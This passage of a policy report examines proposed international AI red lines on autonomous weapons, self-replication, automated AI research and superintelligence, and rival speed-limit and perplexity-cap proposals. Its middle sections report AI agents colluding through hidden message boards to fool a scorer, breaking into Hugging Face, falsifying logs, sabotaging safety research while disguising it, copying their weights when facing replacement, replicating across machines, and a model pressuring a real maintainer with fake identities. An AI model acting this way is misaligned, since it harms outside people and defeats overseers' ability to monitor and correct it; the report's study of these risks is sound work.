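The most influential argument in Washington against a ban is probably that the United States would fall behind. The Congressional Research Service notes in a March 2026 briefing that some defence leaders think the country may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do. This is a good reason to refuse a ban that binds only one side, but a poor reason to refuse a mutual ban unless cheating would be easy. It might be, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one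 without changing how it looks.

### What the two militaries are building

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems through all the armed services. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He wants large numbers of cheap systems alongside expensive ones, and plans to test them in exercises and, where possible, in combat.

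Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October. Trump can create the command under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress looks uncertain. According to the memo Vincent obtained, Hegseth can delegate powers he already holds if Congress does not act.

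Despite its name, the command will handle more than autonomous weapons. Its approved mission covers "unmanned capabilities", which include supply boats and remotely piloted drones. But because its task is to field such systems quickly, it will put pressure on any review that slows them down.

The Pentagon's internal checks look weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the 10 projects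 were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey is more a warning sign than a measure of the whole programme.

China's programmes are harder to judge. In 2020 a state-owned electronics company showed a truck that launched a swarm of loitering munitions, and a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 featured uncrewed aircraft, submarines and four-legged robots. These displays don't show whether people or software choose the targets. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) worried that these weapons could spread to armies with little regard for the law of war, and from them to non-state groups. The same concern applies to American technology once cheap versions are on the market.

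### A Coruña and Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in two main settings, and the United States and China have been reluctant to make commitments in either. One is a series of summits on responsible military AI, whose declarations are not legally binding. Both countries endorsed the first declaration, at The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China did not.

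The other setting is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and China abstaining. By late 2025, the United States had switched to voting against that year's resolution. In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement in A News.

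Any treaty text would more likely come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the convention's role "irreplaceable". Because the convention works by consensus, China can support it while keeping a veto over anything it produces, as can the United States and Russia.

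Before the Review Conference in November 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether they would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal talks on a binding instrument. Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

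Delegates reached the compromise after 4 a.m. on the last night. It gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts now have a mandate to write rules, not just discuss them. But any one of the 128 parties can still block the result in 2028, and the Pentagon's new command should have been running for months by then.

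## Self-replication and other loss-of-control behaviour

Rules on weapons restrict what governments do with AI. Another group of proposed red lines covers what AI systems might do by themselves: copy themselves to other machines, resist shutdown, deceive their developers, or break into computers without being asked to. These behaviours could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

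### Capability and tendency

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's capability and its propensity to copy itself. Capability is whether the model succeeds if it tries, and propensity is whether it tries.

A red line based on capability would not cover a model that repeatedly tries to escape and fails, even though its successor may succeed. It would also prohibit much useful software. To copy itself to a new machine, a model has to get access to it, move large files and start a server, and commercial coding agents do the last two every day.

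A red line based on a model's tendency to replicate itself would miss a model that spreads only when a criminal orders it to. Tendency is also hard to measure, because a model may behave well in tests and badly in a situation the testers didn't think of. A workable rule probably needs to cover both capability and tendency. The more capable a model is of replicating itself, the stronger the evidence its developer should have to provide that it won't do so unasked.

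### The replication experiments

In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that a downloadable model from Meta had made working copies of itself in 50% of trials and one from Alibaba in 90%. The researchers' follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found the ability in 11 of 32 systems. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and had given them access to the machine that would run the copy. The experiments showed a fairly modest capability, and the first paper's title overstates it, because the red line that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 permits copying with human approval.

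In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new machines and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. AISI scored the tasks separately, so the results did not show whether a model could carry out the whole process.

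Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told each model to break into a second computer, install a complete AI system there and start it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy responded to requests.

| Model | Released | Runs refused | Success rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
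| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 11 of 59 | 33% |

Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights. The American models, Claude and GPT, could not access theirs, so they installed Qwen's instead. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

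The team also gave a single prompt to a Qwen model on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. They had provided all four machines, and each target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. A well-run company's network would be much harder to get into, and its staff might notice a transfer of tens of gigabytes.

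The refusals are evidence about only one tendency, which is how readily a model obeys such an order. They also offer little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the list of capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category where it no longer delays a release. These changes may be reasonable if the capability alone is a poor indicator of danger, but a treaty red line on it would be stricter than either company's policy.

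### Do models try it unasked?

There is less evidence on whether models tend to replicate themselves than on whether they can. Air and colleagues cite one experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a newer model would replace them. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate while managing a cluster of servers under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down services that the agent has deployed. In such tests, it is hard to tell whether a model is protecting itself or doing its job, because a good administrator would also start another copy of a failing service.

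Deception is somewhat easier to test. AISI tested whether Claude models would continue sabotaging AI safety research when given work in which the sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview often disguised the sabotage, presenting its work as harmless when its private reasoning showed otherwise.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. They rated the evidence on replication as only speculative because the two studies available to them had opposing results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. However,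 the review covers models available up to mid-2025, and agents attacked real targets in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 problems that test whether AI can exploit real software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, who published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

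Some of the problems were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared system. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They divided up the work of fooling the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to beat.

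The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contain small falsified entries. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

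*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* gives a simpler motive, that the models were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' messages and reasoning, so their version is more convincing. But their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven set questions about a period that OpenAI chose, and it let OpenAI redact non-public information. They couldn't run experiments on the main model involved. The available records were so long that AI agents, which the investigators say are often unreliable, did much of the reading.

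OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A red line that applied only to released models would not have covered the prototype.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The second incident began during a government's own safety testing in late July, when AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, which used seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

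In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's own choices contributed to this behaviour. It had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. But the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed, so this isn't a full explanation.

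*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the task in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 attacked in every replay, although when the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

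Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked after saying that doing so would cause harm. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested for alignment. The difference between models was larger in Anthropic's replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, against 0–13% for three other models.

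These results suggest that a questionnaire would be a poor way to enforce a red line on a model's tendencies, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm and then do the opposite. A test of behaviour is better, provided that the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

### Has anyone crossed a line?

Whether the two incidents crossed a red line depends on the line's wording. They involved break-ins and fake identities, not self-copying, so they did not cross the line on replication. The Beijing scientists' line on cyberattacks covers only those that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the damage from the Hugging Face attack as minimal, so that line was probably not crossed either.

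Their line against systems that unduly increase their own power is a closer fit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. If the line is simply that AI must not break into systems unasked, the agents crossed it. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

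Amodei argues that a line based on damage would come too late. He fears that an equally misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is uncertain, but he is right that the small amount of damage is weak evidence of the agents' intentions.

It is less clear who would have had to declare a breach. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Yet its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to a company presentation cited by Wijk and colleagues. Under a treaty, the US government would have had to answer for a breach it could have learned about only from OpenAI.

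Even a cooperative developer may not know what its models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. In the British case, AISI stopped every run within an hour of a security alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

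Loss-of-control behaviour is harder to monitor in open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that, according to the American security firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped one of AISI's test environments. The model did not try to attack other companies. If a copy on a private server in a third country did try, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government would necessarily find out.

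A duty to declare breaches could also discourage companies from looking for them. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgement calls. Companies might report more honestly if a treaty punished concealing a breach more severely than the breach itself.

### Loss of control in Chinese official documents

China's official texts describe loss of control as a serious danger, though mostly a future one. In September 2024, a national standards committee published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. That version warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. Version 2.0, published a year later, also makes preventing loss of control one of its basic principles.

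Much of this overlaps with the lists that Chinese and Western scientists have signed, which would help negotiators. Self-awareness is the exception. A treaty should leave it out because there is no accepted test for it and a system could copy itself across the internet without being self-aware.

Chinese researchers also disagree about where the line on replication lies. Seven months after the Fudan team announced that AI had crossed it, the Shanghai laboratory found, in an earlier edition of its report, that none of the models it tested had crossed any of its red lines. The United States and China could easily have the same disagreement unless they agreed on the test as well as the prohibition.

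### Should governments ban the research?

A more drastic idea, which has some merit, is to prohibit loss-of-control research altogether. A test on the open internet can cause the harm it is meant to measure, and both of the summer's main incidents began as tests of dangerous skills. Air and colleagues have also published the code and prompts from their replication experiments.

"Loss-of-control research" can mean building a powerful system that might escape, or studying a small, flawed model to learn how to prevent that. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained small models on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and the models began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects too. The smallest had only half a billion weights. A model that small is too weak to pose a serious loss-of-control risk, and researchers can examine it and test repairs with little computing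 power.

A treaty that banned creating or testing AI systems that deceive their developers or copy themselves would stop companies from deliberately building dangerous agents. It would also stop the work on small models, RepliBench and AISI's replays, in which no action reached the real internet. Governments would then have no good way to find out whether a model had crossed any of the other lines. A ban only on research intended to study loss of control would not have covered the OpenAI incident, because the company was testing cybersecurity skills.

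Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible research already limits the evidence researchers can collect on the most dangerous behaviours, since a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous. A ban would limit that evidence further. Amodei argues that today's models are the first capable enough for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong, and he wants to slow progress to give researchers time to do so. His company would benefit from a rule that let its research continue, but the replays of Mythos 5 support his point.

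A better rule would depend on what the model can do and how well the laboratory contains it. Researchers could study weak models freely, while work on strong ones would require a simulated internet and live monitoring. AISI is already introducing live monitoring and tighter network controls. Deciding which models count as weak would be hard. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre chip and still produced a working copy in a third of the runs it did not refuse, so an exemption based on size would need a limit well below 27 billion parameters.

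## Limits on AI that develops more capable AI

The red line that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 covered self-improvement as well as self-copying, and AI companies are deliberately moving towards it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that several of them openly aim to automate AI research, and that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to do so by 2028. This would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI, which then does the same with less and less human involvement. It is enough for models to write the training code, choose the experiments and interpret the results for the next model, even if no model rewrites its own weights.

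By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Writing code is probably easier than judging which experiments are worth running, where IFP finds the evidence of progress less clear. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development tasks, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude completed a complex task from a simple instruction, under human supervision, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks. A version of Claude did the grading, and people checked the results.

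It is less certain how much AI's help speeds up AI progress. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But IFP notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. Even full automation might only sustain the current pace, since experiments need scarce chips and good ideas may get harder to find.

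### Why slow it and not ban it

A ban would need a cut-off for how much of AI development may be automated. The experts in London expected any cut-off to look arbitrary because AI already helps to build AI. A speed limit avoids some of this difficulty because it only has to leave people enough time to examine each new model before that model helps to build the next one.

Amodei (2026) gives other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He does want to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human in the process, and sees a speed limit as the way to do so. The case for a speed limit depends on the extra time being useful. People who doubt that any realistic delay would make such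 systems safe tend to favour a full ban.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

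The letter asks for the ability to slow down but does not call for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. A government could hold all of them to the same rule at once.

This modest request made the letter easy to sign, and it also drew the sharpest criticism. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter understates the danger. Soares doubts that the "security measures" and "oversight" it mentions could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. By one rough count from the first day, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many were senior, though, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed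 the request.

### What the Institute for Progress would do with it

IFP assesses the letter's claims separately. It finds empirical support for the claim that full automation is approaching, considers the claims about serious risk plausible but hard to test, and calls "pacing" too vague to be a policy. Under its own conditional version, governments and companies would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and researchers to safety work or to practical applications of existing AI. One possible threshold is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.

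IFP recommends using the official US–China AI dialogue to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research, and to discuss which verification technologies the two governments might use and in what circumstances. It cites as a precedent the safety commitments that both American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024. It also wants other countries with national AI institutes to join the work, partly because American and Chinese developers both use computing power in third countries.

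None of this would limit research yet. That is a reasonable place to start, since the two sides can discuss what a dangerous speed-up would look like without admitting that one is under way. But the same report urges Washington to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks tighter controls could extend it to more than two years, which would give the United States more time and leverage. If Washington followed this advice, China would be discussing shared restraint with a government that was trying to widen its lead.

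### Amodei's three steps and the waiting period

Amodei set out a three-step plan in September. First, each company embeds outside evaluators in its offices and gives them the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen in that order.

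Amodei's November essay turns the second step into principles for a law, including a speed limit. For 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes a new frontier model, nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and that under the proposed law a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

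To illustrate why, the table gives the number of model generations that would fit into a year if work on each could begin only after the wait for the previous one ended. The 75-day figure is the midpoint of Amodei's range.

| Time to develop a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 4.6 |

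If each generation takes 30 days to develop, about 12 fit in a year without a wait, about 8 with Anthropic's 14-day wait and about 3.5 with the 75-day wait. The wait has little effect on a company that takes half a year per generation but greatly slows one that takes a week. Even if development took no time, a 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26.

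The real slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model could continue doing research during the wait. The rule also limits how often models improve but not by how much, so a company might save up its ideas for larger improvements. It would also need a definition of a new model, because a company that updated one model a little every day could argue that it never finished a new one. The exemption for safety research is another weakness, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it a better researcher too.

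Fourteen days also looks short for finding out what is wrong with a model. In the cases described earlier, Anthropic took until August to discover that a Claude model had broken into a real system in January. More time seems to help. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is Anthropic's account of its own diligence, but the delay was a significant sacrifice in an industry where American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart.

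Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also suspects that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. This second objection applies less to a waiting period than to most regulation, because companies don't need lawyers to wait and the rule covers only frontier models.

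### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, the day Amodei's plan became news. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues that companies should agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They are risk thresholds rather than red lines, because a developer could pass each one after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

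Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, though it does suggest perplexity as a yardstick.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Suppose a model gives two successive words of a sentence probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the typical probability per word. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually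 report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. He says a recent model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects more such surprises at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible requirement is a replacement for today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

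The measure is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous skill will come next. It also works no matter how much of the research AI does, which matters because Pachocki thinks AI could rapidly produce many better training methods as soon as 2027.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The biggest is that loss measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, which can greatly improve its abilities without lowering its loss.

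IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is an index that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects developers to learn to game the measure once it becomes a target. A limit on the first stage would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat for higher scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays another problem from Anthropic's reply, which is that laboratories could use their time at the limit to find better training methods.

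Pachocki had already conceded that advances outside the first stage are a weakness of perplexity as a measure, and it misses much of the progress in AI. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap left companies no other way to improve.

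Halving the speed would still be very valuable. Perplexity seems inadequate as the only limit but useful as one of several. Kaplan's alternatives include benchmarks that test finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Counting compute would not be an easy solution either. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the level at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply.

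### If China had to accept the same rule

American companies designed these proposals mainly with one another in mind. If China also signed up, the effect would depend on how the rule defined the frontier. If the waiting period applied only to models that beat the best in the world, Chinese laboratories, which are some months behind, would almost never have to wait. The rule would formally bind both countries but in practice restrain only the United States. If it applied to any model that beat its own country's best, both would have to wait, and the American lead would stay at roughly the same number of months.

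Unlike a waiting period, a cap on capability lets the follower catch up, because the leader reaches the cap first and stops. Washington should therefore prefer a waiting period and Beijing a cap, unless American companies could also be the first to show adequate safeguards and move past the cap before Chinese companies reached it.

Americans fear that only the United States would wait. In the worst case, three waits of 75 days would use up a seven-month lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is unlikely, because Chinese laboratories get much of their speed from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy methods already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if American laboratories slowed down. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be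 13 or 14 months behind without this help. The evidence on distillation is thin, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the argument gives good reason to doubt that China would simply overtake the United States.

Amodei's rule would impose a waiting period on research with a new model but not on its sale. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude in China. If Anthropic released a model during the waiting period, a Chinese laboratory could use it for AI research before Anthropic could. An American law would have to delay public release as well, or it would restrict the developer while leaving foreign competitors free to do research with the model. Chinese open-weight models raise the same problem in reverse, since anyone in the world can use them for research as soon as they are released.

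Measurement would be even harder. OpenAI's published figures come from testing its models on the company's own internal code, which it is very unlikely to share with China. A joint test would need text that no developer in either country had trained on, held by someone both governments trusted not to leak it. The testers would also need the probabilities a model assigns to that text before the second stage of training, which ordinary customers cannot see. Outsiders can measure this for some open-weight models, as Ivanov did, so Americans could check some Chinese models, but China could check almost nothing about the closed American ones.

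### What China has said

Beijing's response to the September essay was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). They were reacting mainly to Amodei's support for export controls, which he hoped would widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Industry commentator Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

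Xiang has a point. Export controls and a speed limit are compatible for the United States, because a larger lead makes slowing down less risky, but together they amount to asking China to stay behind. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. That position leaves room for a rule that treats both countries' progress as a risk, but not for one paired with a plan to widen the American lead.

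These reactions are not responses to the 60-to-90-day wait or the perplexity limit, which were proposed later. Chinese laboratories have accepted some related principles. Some signed the Seoul commitments on risk thresholds, and Z.ai signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which includes self-improvement among its examples. Neither text limits how fast a company may move from one model to the next. The official dialogue could begin with a smaller matter, such as a common way to report how much of each laboratory's research is done by AI. Anthropic has already published such figures, and Chinese companies could do the same without accepting any limit.

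## A ban on building superintelligence

Waiting periods and capability limits would slow the arrival of superintelligence, but some scientists, campaigners and politicians want governments to stop anyone from building it. The most detailed plan is a draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

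### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand for a ban had become widely known a month earlier, on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work would be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories.

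Both conditions have to hold, so a proof of safety would not end the ban if most people still opposed superintelligence. Since the ban could end, it is a moratorium, which is less absolute than a red line in the strict sense.

Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the institute's own polling agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. That suggests broad sympathy, but it is easier to agree with one sentence than to accept the sacrifices a ban would require.

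### A bill in Congress

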